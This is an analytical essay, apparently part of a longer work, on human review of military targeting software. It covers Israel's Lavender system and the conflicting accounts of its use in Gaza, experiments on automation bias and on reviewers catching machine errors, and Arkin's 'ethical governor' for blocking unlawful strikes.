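Israel's Lavender program marked people as suspected militants during the Gaza war. An Israeli intelligence officer said he checked dozens of these targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each. By comparison, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one target. Lavender is a decision-support system because people approved the strikes, but journalists and the Israeli military give very different accounts of what that approval involved.

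### What six officers described

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the magazine's Hebrew sister site, Local Call. The report relies mainly on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for them in everyone else. The officers did not list those characteristics, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives some for a similar machine, such as sharing a WhatsApp group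 with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) call its method positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people whose status nobody has established, then scores those people by how closely they resemble the militants. A high score indicates only resemblance, which may have an innocent explanation, and a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that someone is a militant. Somebody then sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

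One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Four of the officers said that the list held 37,000 people at its peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, B. said, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants.

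About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90% of the time. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If the 90% rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 by mistake.

The true number was probably higher. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, but Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members, according to +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*. For both figures to be right, Lavender would have had to find all of those members and at least 3,300 from Islamic Jihad. It is also unclear whether the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas or membership of its military wing, because Abraham describes it both ways. A clerk in a Hamas-run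 ministry might count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

B. used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, for example by listening to a recording of the person's voice. The military wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably an error. But B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and this check would miss those cases.

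The 20-second figure comes from B. alone and covers only the identification of the target. A strike still required an examination of the expected civilian harm. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Even the fastest reviewer in the invented queue had three times as long for each case.

### From a name to a bombed house

Lavender marked people, while a second program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other physical objects. +972 Magazine's sources said these included the private homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said on the record that software of this kind had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year for Gaza.

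A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer could then mark the house for bombing. The officers said that the army preferred to attack people at home because its surveillance system could easily link each person to a house. They also said that most of these homes had no military activity.

Two officers said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. B. recalled a limit of 15, then five, then a higher number again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander on several occasions. Three officers said that the army attacked junior militants with unguided bombs to save its more expensive ones. An unguided bomb would usually bring down the whole house.

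These limits depended on knowing who was inside. B. said that in the first week "you didn't really count people", and the software used to estimate the number of residents was inaccurate, according to the investigation. On several occasions, the bomb hit when the target himself was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

The officers disagree about how long this lasted. One said the army bombed junior militants on a massive scale for only a week or two, then stopped to save munitions. Another said the limit of 20 applied for most of his service. A third said everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking tools only after several weeks. If the first officer is right, the mass strikes were ending around the time the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists. Nobody outside the army can say how many people died because of a Lavender score.

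### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military says that reports of AI selecting targets are "completely false". In an official explanation last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024), it describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It says that the database is not a list of people whom forces may attack, and that an analyst may not identify someone as a target only because they appear in it.

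The military describes three stages of human review. A trained intelligence analyst examines the sources and decides whether a person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorized intelligence officer must approve that finding. A separate operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. Gospel is subject to the same rules, so analysts use its suggestions only to decide where to look.

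The military says its staff individually assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. This contradicts the officers, who described a fixed number of permitted deaths for a whole class of people. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft release unguided bombs at a computed point to make them accurate. It also accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in homes, schools and hospitals. The six officers partly agreed with this accusation, but said it did not explain the strikes on junior militants at home.

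The same statement says that the army does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is difficult to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, which Abraham obtained on video. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold. However, he did not name Lavender, and it was Abraham who added, in brackets, that the threshold was for attacking. It could instead have been the score at which an analyst starts to look at someone. The speaker also stressed that people make the decisions.

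The official account mostly describes what the rules require. It contains no figures for how long analysts spent on each target in October 2023 or how often they rejected one. The army says its regulations do not permit the shortcut, but the six officers said the army itself had authorized it. The dispute is therefore about more than whether officers under pressure departed from the rules.

### The reviewer's position

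| | According to the officers | According to the military |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer knew | That Lavender had marked the person, and that about one mark in ten was wrong | The sources behind a suggestion, and any other relevant intelligence |
| What the reviewer could find out | Very little in 20 seconds, and no one had to look at the raw intelligence | Whatever an independent examination of the sources showed |
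| What the reviewer could refuse | Women, and strikes above the civilian limit | Any target that did not meet the legal definition |
| What the reviewer was expected to do | Treat the mark much like an order and keep up the supply of targets | Treat the software's output as a lead and reach an independent conclusion |

According to the officers, adding a target was much easier than removing one. One said he had added about 1,200 new people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Superiors shouted at B.'s team to bring more targets, but none of the officers described anyone asking why a target had been approved. Sources quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said that before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign off on it.

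*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems can support repression, argues that the option to defer to Lavender limited chances to contest its results. B. said he "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October. Another argued that verification was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander. Angry people do make bad judgements, so B.'s argument gives some support for using software as a check on people, but it does not explain why people should stop checking the software.

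### What later evidence adds

The Guardian's April 2024 report of the same story was not independent confirmation, because +972 Magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The best independent evidence concerns the civilian limit. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. Officers could therefore approve such strikes without the escalation that American thresholds had usually required for low-level targets.

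The army told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but had stayed within the law, according to The Forward. So two unnamed officers are no longer the only source for the figure of 20, and the army accepts that it loosened some rules. Airwars data on the effects include 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools, including Lavender and Gospel, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It concluded that using them risked breaking the rules on distinction and precautions. Woodcock and Rehak go further and argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations. Both analyses depend on journalists' reports about the software and its use. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify those reports unless the army gives access to its systems.

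In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *‘NAZA’*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, again anonymous. It describes an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their normal lives, with a television on or a baby crying, when he cleared the strike (Abraham and Szor 2026). The film's testimony is strong evidence of what people knew, but it adds less corroboration than 24 new accounts would, because some of it had already appeared in Abraham's articles.

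United Nations bodies have mostly judged the war as a whole. According to a legal commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, a UN special rapporteur and a UN commission both concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects that conclusion. These findings concern the campaign's conduct and intent, and do not establish how anyone reviewed a Lavender target.

### A failure of control, or a policy

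If the officers' account is broadly accurate, one reading is that human control failed. Like the button-presser in Horowitz and Scharre's light-bulb example, the reviewer lacked the information to judge whether a strike was lawful, and did not catch it when Lavender had marked a man by mistake. On this reading, the army should give reviewers more time, show them the evidence, and measure how often they catch errors.

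Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, interprets the same facts as a policy carried out as intended. He cites the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. When told the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the army had announced 15,000. Abraham and Szor likewise say their film is about orders and policies, not deviations from them.

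The officers' descriptions fit this second reading quite well. Commanders knew of the 10% error rate before they approved the lists. People set the threshold, the civilian limit, the preference for attacking homes and the choice of bomb. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. The system may have closely tracked its commanders' reasons, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, and under their theory an unlawful attack can still be under meaningful human control.

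A rough calculation compares the effect of better target review with that of a lower limit on civilian deaths. It assumes 100 strikes on men marked by Lavender, each at home with ten civilians, as in one officer's example. If everyone in the houses dies and ten of the marked men are themselves civilians, the strikes kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect reviewer would cancel the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 of them, or about 11%, but the other 900 would still die. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike, properly applied, would stop all 100 strikes. B. complained that when the limit was five, "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it".

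Better review could therefore have saved a man who had borrowed his brother's phone, and his family. Whether the families of correctly identified militants survived depended far more on whoever set the limit. The software still affected these families. Israeli officers had previously needed a long investigation before approving the assassination of one person at home, which kept the list to a few dozen senior operatives. In his book, the commander of Unit 8200 called such human work a "bottleneck", but it had also restricted how many homes the army could bomb, whether or not anyone had intended it as a safeguard.

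## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target worked fast, with little evidence and under pressure to approve more, so his account cannot show which of these conditions let errors through. Experimenters can vary each condition separately. A reviewer may miss a machine's mistake because they trust it too much, have too little time, have nothing to check it against, or see mistakes so rarely that they stop looking. A reviewer can also reject correct advice. Military researchers have long worried about both failures. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, a laboratory study from 2001, examined both in the use of electronic aids that help gunners recognize friendly troops.

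Nobody can run these experiments with real strikes, so participants judge pictures, videos or replica screens, and no one dies if they are wrong.

### How far soldiers trust the software

The largest study with military personnel found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky reports the finding on automation bias in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), and cautions that this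 is a single study with clear limitations.

The result shows that soldiers can be warier of software than of colleagues, but they might still approve too many bad strikes recommended by either. To find out whether people catch errors, an experimenter has to give them wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) ran such an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with a university background, who had done the same task in 2022.

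In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 20 times in 516 (3.9%), and civilians 143 times in 1,592 (9.0%). Only about half of those rounds can have contained wrong advice, so the risk of following wrong advice was roughly double these percentages. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that risk at 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The statistical model adjusts for this, but it can't separate the effect of West Point's training from the other differences between an American cadet in 2025 and a young civilian in another country three years earlier.

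The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5%) as when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, so a manufacturer's false assurance could presumably mislead cadets in the same way.

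People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than people who know least. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the same nine countries. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. These figures combine switches to right and wrong answers, so they show that the best-informed people relied on AI less, but not that they judged its advice better.

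*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 officer cadets in Australia played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Labels on the screen, supposedly from recognition software, were correct, wrong or absent.

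The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear video, the cadets decided correctly 79% of the time with correct labels, 78% with none and 76% with wrong ones. In blurred video they did best with wrong labels, at 72%, probably by chance. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect, and some cadets found the clips so slow that they felt no urgency.

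### Advice that nobody can check

Two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had very different results. The 558 participants, students in the first experiment and a broader online sample in the second, played drone operators. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as showing enemies and half as showing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

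The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

Participants could not look at the mark again, and no one told them afterwards who had been right, so they could check the robot's answer only against their memory. In the first experiment, those who deferred to the robot had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their own answer. Deferring to a competent adviser is sensible when a person is unsure, but these participants wrongly assumed that the robot was competent, and the experiment gave them no way to check.

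The West Point cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide to identifying features, and the Australians watched the scene themselves. Both groups largely resisted wrong advice. Their studies differed from Holbrook's in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a reviewer's access to evidence matters at least as much as their attitude to machines. An officer who sees a name and a score, but not the intelligence behind them, is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should use trained personnel.

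### Running out of time

M. L. Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support that people tend to ignore or not look for information that contradicts a computer's solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. Time pressure likely has this effect because people rely on automation to cope with the extra work, according to *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study of missile strike planning by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings.

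Time pressure also causes errors that have nothing to do with trust. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants classified objects as hostile or non-hostile by following a decision tree. Each two-minute round contained six, nine, 12 or 15 cases. The results of the 18 participants whom the researchers analysed fitted a simple model fairly well. A person needs 12 seconds per case and finishes ten, and the software classifies the rest at random. If a is the person's accuracy on finished cases, overall accuracy with N cases, where N is more than ten, is:

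accuracy = (10a + 0.5(N − 10)) / N

Suppose someone judges 90% of finished cases correctly. Their accuracy across all cases, finished or not, is 83% with 12 cases and 77% with 15. They judge the finished cases equally well either way, so they need fewer cases or more time, and warning them about automation bias would not help.

A medical study provides some evidence that rushed people also defer more to machines. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), AI advice led participants to correct 29 wrong evaluations and to abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure did not significantly change their average accuracy. But when participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one, those under time pressure made larger errors (27.8 on average, compared with 19.4 without it) and moved closer to the AI's answer. Estimating a value from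 a tissue image is very different from approving a strike, but both involve revising a judgement in light of a machine's.

### When the machine is usually right

In most of these experiments the machine was wrong about half the time, which would be a very poor record for a system in service. Such frequent errors are also easier to catch, because participants soon learn to expect them.

When automation is more reliable, its remaining errors can do more damage. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarizes an experiment on a command-and-control task in which operators lost more accuracy when highly reliable automation failed. The loss was greater when the software recommended a decision than when it only organized information. Operators did worst at the first failure. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found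 that people made significantly more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

More accurate software can still be the safer choice for an army, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one program is wrong in ten cases out of 100 and its wary reviewer catches eight of those errors, so two get through. A better program is wrong in two cases out of 100, but its complacent reviewer catches only one error in five, so an average of 1.6 get through. The second arrangement is slightly safer, but a commander who counted on its reviewer to catch four errors in five would be badly mistaken.

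### Which remedies have worked?

A common suggestion is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets both gave theirs first, but more than half of Holbrook's participants still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the step may have helped somewhat. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think analytically reduced overtrust. No one has shown that such measures work for decisions about strikes.

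Showing the machine's uncertainty had mixed results at best. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested 36 active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure walked towards the soldiers, who had to tell from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Each soldier went through three versions. One showed only a box around the figure at first, and the other two started with a display of the estimated threat, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots.

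The displays did not clearly reduce errors overall. For distant figures in unmixed camouflage, they made soldiers less cautious where caution had been useful. When soldiers called such a figure an enemy, they were wrong 18% of the time with the plain box, 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. The sample is small, but an army should know about this effect before it issues such displays, because these errors mean shooting at friends.

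Explanations had a clearer effect on Israeli personnel. When the software gave more detail about its recommendation, they became as willing to approve strikes it proposed as strikes proposed by human officers. *Black Box Warfare* describes their evaluations as more thoughtful, but more detail could also be more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues warn that some explanations increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A useful test would include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations and count how many recommendations of this kind reviewers reject.

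Training might help, but this is unproven because the West Point study compared existing groups and did not assign anyone to a course. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting deliberate errors in an AI system's output, which would also make errors less rare. In its military example, operators who fail to report the errors are flagged as possibly over-reliant and might then have to work through a checklist. The paper includes no trial of whether the drills improve anyone's judgement.

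Planted errors would let a commander estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches, but the estimate would be rough unless the drill used many cases or pooled results from several reviewers. For example, if a reviewer catches 16 out of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If the planted cases were strike requests, the software would also have to guarantee that they could never reach a weapon.

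None of these studies tested a second human reviewer. The closest evidence comes from West Point cadets, who changed their answers about as often after a human analyst's advice (6.1%) as after an AI's (6.5%). A colleague who has made the same mistake as an AI could therefore be just as misleading. Two reviewers who each miss one error in five would together miss one in 25 only if their mistakes were independent.

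### Rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and civilians in 45%. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they used only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would have received it about 524 times, which is very close to the 516 rounds they counted. The "rejections" therefore seem to include rounds in which cadets already had the right answer.

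If the cadets were as accurate as in practice, about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections were of this kind. That leaves roughly 30 real rejections out of some 60 chances to correct a mistake. The researchers' broader conclusion still holds, because the cadets would have rejected about half of the valid corrections while following only 8% of the wrong advice. Some of these cadets may have been confident in their first answer without distrusting the AI.

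Ignoring a machine that is right can also kill people. In the Australian experiment, one of the harmless objects was an unusually shaped camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimated that a cadet watching clear video had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when the person in it held a rifle, but only a 32% chance when the person held the camera. Correct labels made no measurable difference. Many cadets evidently shot someone holding a camera even though the software had labelled the scene correctly.

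Whether a reviewer improves on the machine depends on both kinds of mistake. Let e be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and r the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. Let w be how much worse a wrongful strike is than the loss of a valid target. The reviewer does more good than harm if:

r < w × c × e / (1 − e)

The table shows the highest tolerable r for a reviewer who catches half of the errors. All the figures are invented.

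| Machine's error rate | If both mistakes count equally | If a wrongful strike counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 56% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% |

If the machine is wrong in one case out of ten, and rejecting a good proposal counts as much as allowing a wrongful strike, a reviewer who rejects even 6% of good proposals makes the overall result slightly worse. If a wrongful strike counts ten times as much, the same reviewer is well worth having.

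A person and a machine working together should outperform either one alone. To do so, they must make different mistakes, and the person must recognize which of them is right. None of these results shows a team achieving this. Experiments could estimate c and r for a particular screen, caseload and group of reviewers, but not w, because somebody has to decide how many valid targets an army should give up to avoid one wrongful strike.

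## The ethical governor and whether automated blocking satisfies the law

Human reviewers miss some of a machine's errors and reject some of its good proposals, so an army might prefer software that refuses unlawful attacks by itself. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype called an "ethical governor" in the late 2000s. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that researchers generally credit his group with the first working program for ethical reasoning by machines. The US Army Research Office supported the work, and the group demonstrated the prototype in simulation. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get "little or no feedback", so he could not say whether the Pentagon would use the governor.

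### Between the plan and the weapon

The ethical governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Ulam and Duncan placed the governor between the software that plans a robot's actions and the controls of its weapons. When the software proposes an attack, the governor can allow it, change the weapon or release point, or block it. If it blocks the attack, it reports which rule the attack would have broken so that the software or a person can plan something else.

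The governor works with two kinds of rule. *Prohibitions* come from the law of war or the orders for the mission, for example a ban on attacking hospitals. *Obligations* come from the mission's orders, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If F₁, F₂ and so on are the conditions that forbid an attack, and O₁, O₂ and so on are those that require one, then:

permission to fire = not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

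The ethical governor blocks any attack that no order requires, even one that breaks no rule. This makes leaving out an obligation a much safer programming mistake than leaving out a prohibition. The first makes the robot hold fire when it should have attacked, while the second may let it attack a hospital.

Before either test applies, the robot's sensors assign each potential target to a class, such as combatant, with a degree of certainty. The robot may attack only if that certainty is above a threshold set before the mission. Arkin and his co-authors call it a major assumption that robots will be able to identify targets accurately in combat. Dennis and Fisher point out that the test scenarios supplied the identifications in advance. The demonstrations therefore show only how the governor acts when targets have been correctly identified.

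### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In one scenario, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds a small enemy convoy inside a zone where its orders permit attacks. A hospital is to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. For the demonstration, the planning software proposes to attack every enemy target it identifies, so the governor is the only restraint.

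The governor first turns the scene into statements that are true or false, such as "target within kill zone". It finds that the order to engage convoys applies and that no prohibition does. It then searches for a way to carry out the attack, starting with the most effective weapon. In the invented weapon data, a bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20% and the chain gun 2%.

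For the bomb, the governor discards any possible release point that would damage the hospital and estimates the harm from each of the others. It compares the least harmful result with a table that sets acceptable collateral damage according to the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. This mission is rated 2 because nobody expected important targets, and at that level the table permits only "low" damage. The governor finds a release point from which the bomb would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allows the attack.

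The published algorithm returns the first weapon that passes, so it never evaluates the Hellfires. In the data, the danger radius for civilians is 20 feet for a Hellfire and 2,000 feet for the bomb. If each missile's chance of success were independent, all four together would have a 59% chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴), 31 percentage points less than the bomb. The law requires attackers to consider civilian harm when choosing weapons, so somebody ought to decide whether that difference is worth the risk to the taxi, but here the order of the search decides it. A programmer could easily make the software compare all the weapons, but a person would still have to say how much effectiveness to give up to save each civilian life.

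In a second scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because the target is close to a cultural landmark. This resembles a case reported in 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The programmed rule is arguably stricter than the law, which does not make soldiers immune merely because they gather near a protected place. The rule also requires a definition of "close", and the law gives no distance in metres. The people who translate the law into rules have to settle many points like this long before any particular attack.

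### The responsibility advisor and the override

A companion program deals with the people who send the robot out. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe five steps before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
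3. The program explains each obligation in plain words, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
4. The program does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

In the only test reported, an experimenter played the part of a new user on two missions. One was the cemetery mission, and the other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three insurgents who were planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. Later experiments were left to test whether such displays make operators follow the law more closely. An operator could click through every screen and sign without understanding any of them, and would then fail the tracing condition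 of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

The operator can also override the governor in either direction:

| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack without giving a reason, but releasing a blocked attack requires coded authorization from two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior. The program first shows them each rule they are about to break, and afterwards it notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against such releases and say it may be wise to leave the option out, so that the governor's only possible error is failing to fire.

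The table describes what programmers call an exclusive "or", which would be dangerous if anyone built it literally. Suppose the operator presses override to stop an attack, and the governor then receives new data and blocks it too. If the override is still on, the two refusals cancel out and the weapon can fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but it would be safer to make "stop" a separate command that always takes priority.

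### The case for letting software refuse

Software is well suited to enforcing some prohibitions. A program can instantly compare coordinates with a list of hospitals or the edge of a permitted zone, and it can do so all night without tiring. Nor can an impatient superior pressure it by shouting for more targets, as happened to the Israeli officers who used Lavender.

Software also has no fear or anger. Arkin and colleagues observe that soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, and that this defence is never needed for a robot, because its makers can program it to put civilian lives above its own survival. An uncrewed Patriot battery, for example, could have held fire on the British Tornado in 2003 and risked only equipment.

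Human Rights Watch took the opposite view of emotion in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which argued that compassion is an important check on the killing of civilians. Michael Schmitt, who taught law at the US Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that emotions also lead to atrocities, and cited Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. He also doubted that having a human look at a target is a reliable safeguard. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, looked at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

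The broadest argument for automated blocking is that the law of war governs what armed forces do, regardless of the mechanism that produced it. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that an autonomous weapon is permissible in a given situation if it can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. The state that wants to use the weapon would have to prove that it meets the standard.

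Heller adds that the law mostly follows a "machine logic". It sorts people and things into one of two categories, such as combatant or civilian, usually by what an observer can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and one who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. These rules are simple because frightened people have to apply them quickly, and that simplicity also makes them easier to program.

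Heller's critics, including Marta Bo, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, object that developers train and test these systems on limited data, so a good test score may mean little in a new war. Heller answers that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, least of all for a real fear of death. His answer is fair but incomplete, because soldiers make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand drones with the same software will all repeat one mistake until somebody corrects it.

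The comparison with soldiers is also stronger as a moral argument than as a legal one. If two weapons would achieve the same result, there is a strong moral reason, and often a legal duty, to choose the one that would kill fewer civilians. But the law does not excuse an attacker for skipping a feasible check because an average soldier would have done worse.

### What a refusal leaves undone

Blocking is well suited to rules that forbid something, because a blocked attack cannot hit a civilian. But the duties of precaution also require attackers to seek information and consider alternatives. Arkin's governor does a little of this when it searches for a release point, but only within the attack it receives. In the convoy scenario, a human planner might have waited twenty minutes until the convoy had left the town. The governor would not have blocked the attack for that reason, because the attack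 broke no rule.

*Losing Humanity* hardly discussed precautions, as Schmitt complained, but the ICRC has since made them central. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), dated December 2025, holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and cannot delegate this to a machine. It says that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation device does not in itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Instructions issued before an attack are also not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch.

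The ICRC's opinion carries weight but does not bind governments, and the position paper acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons. The ICRC's reading is best supported for verification and proportionality, which the treaty assigns to people. It is weaker for the duty to cancel an attack, which the treaty does not assign to anyone by name. A governor seems to fulfill that duty if it can detect a bus entering the area and stop the attack. Even the ICRC wants weapons that nobody can call back to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes them.

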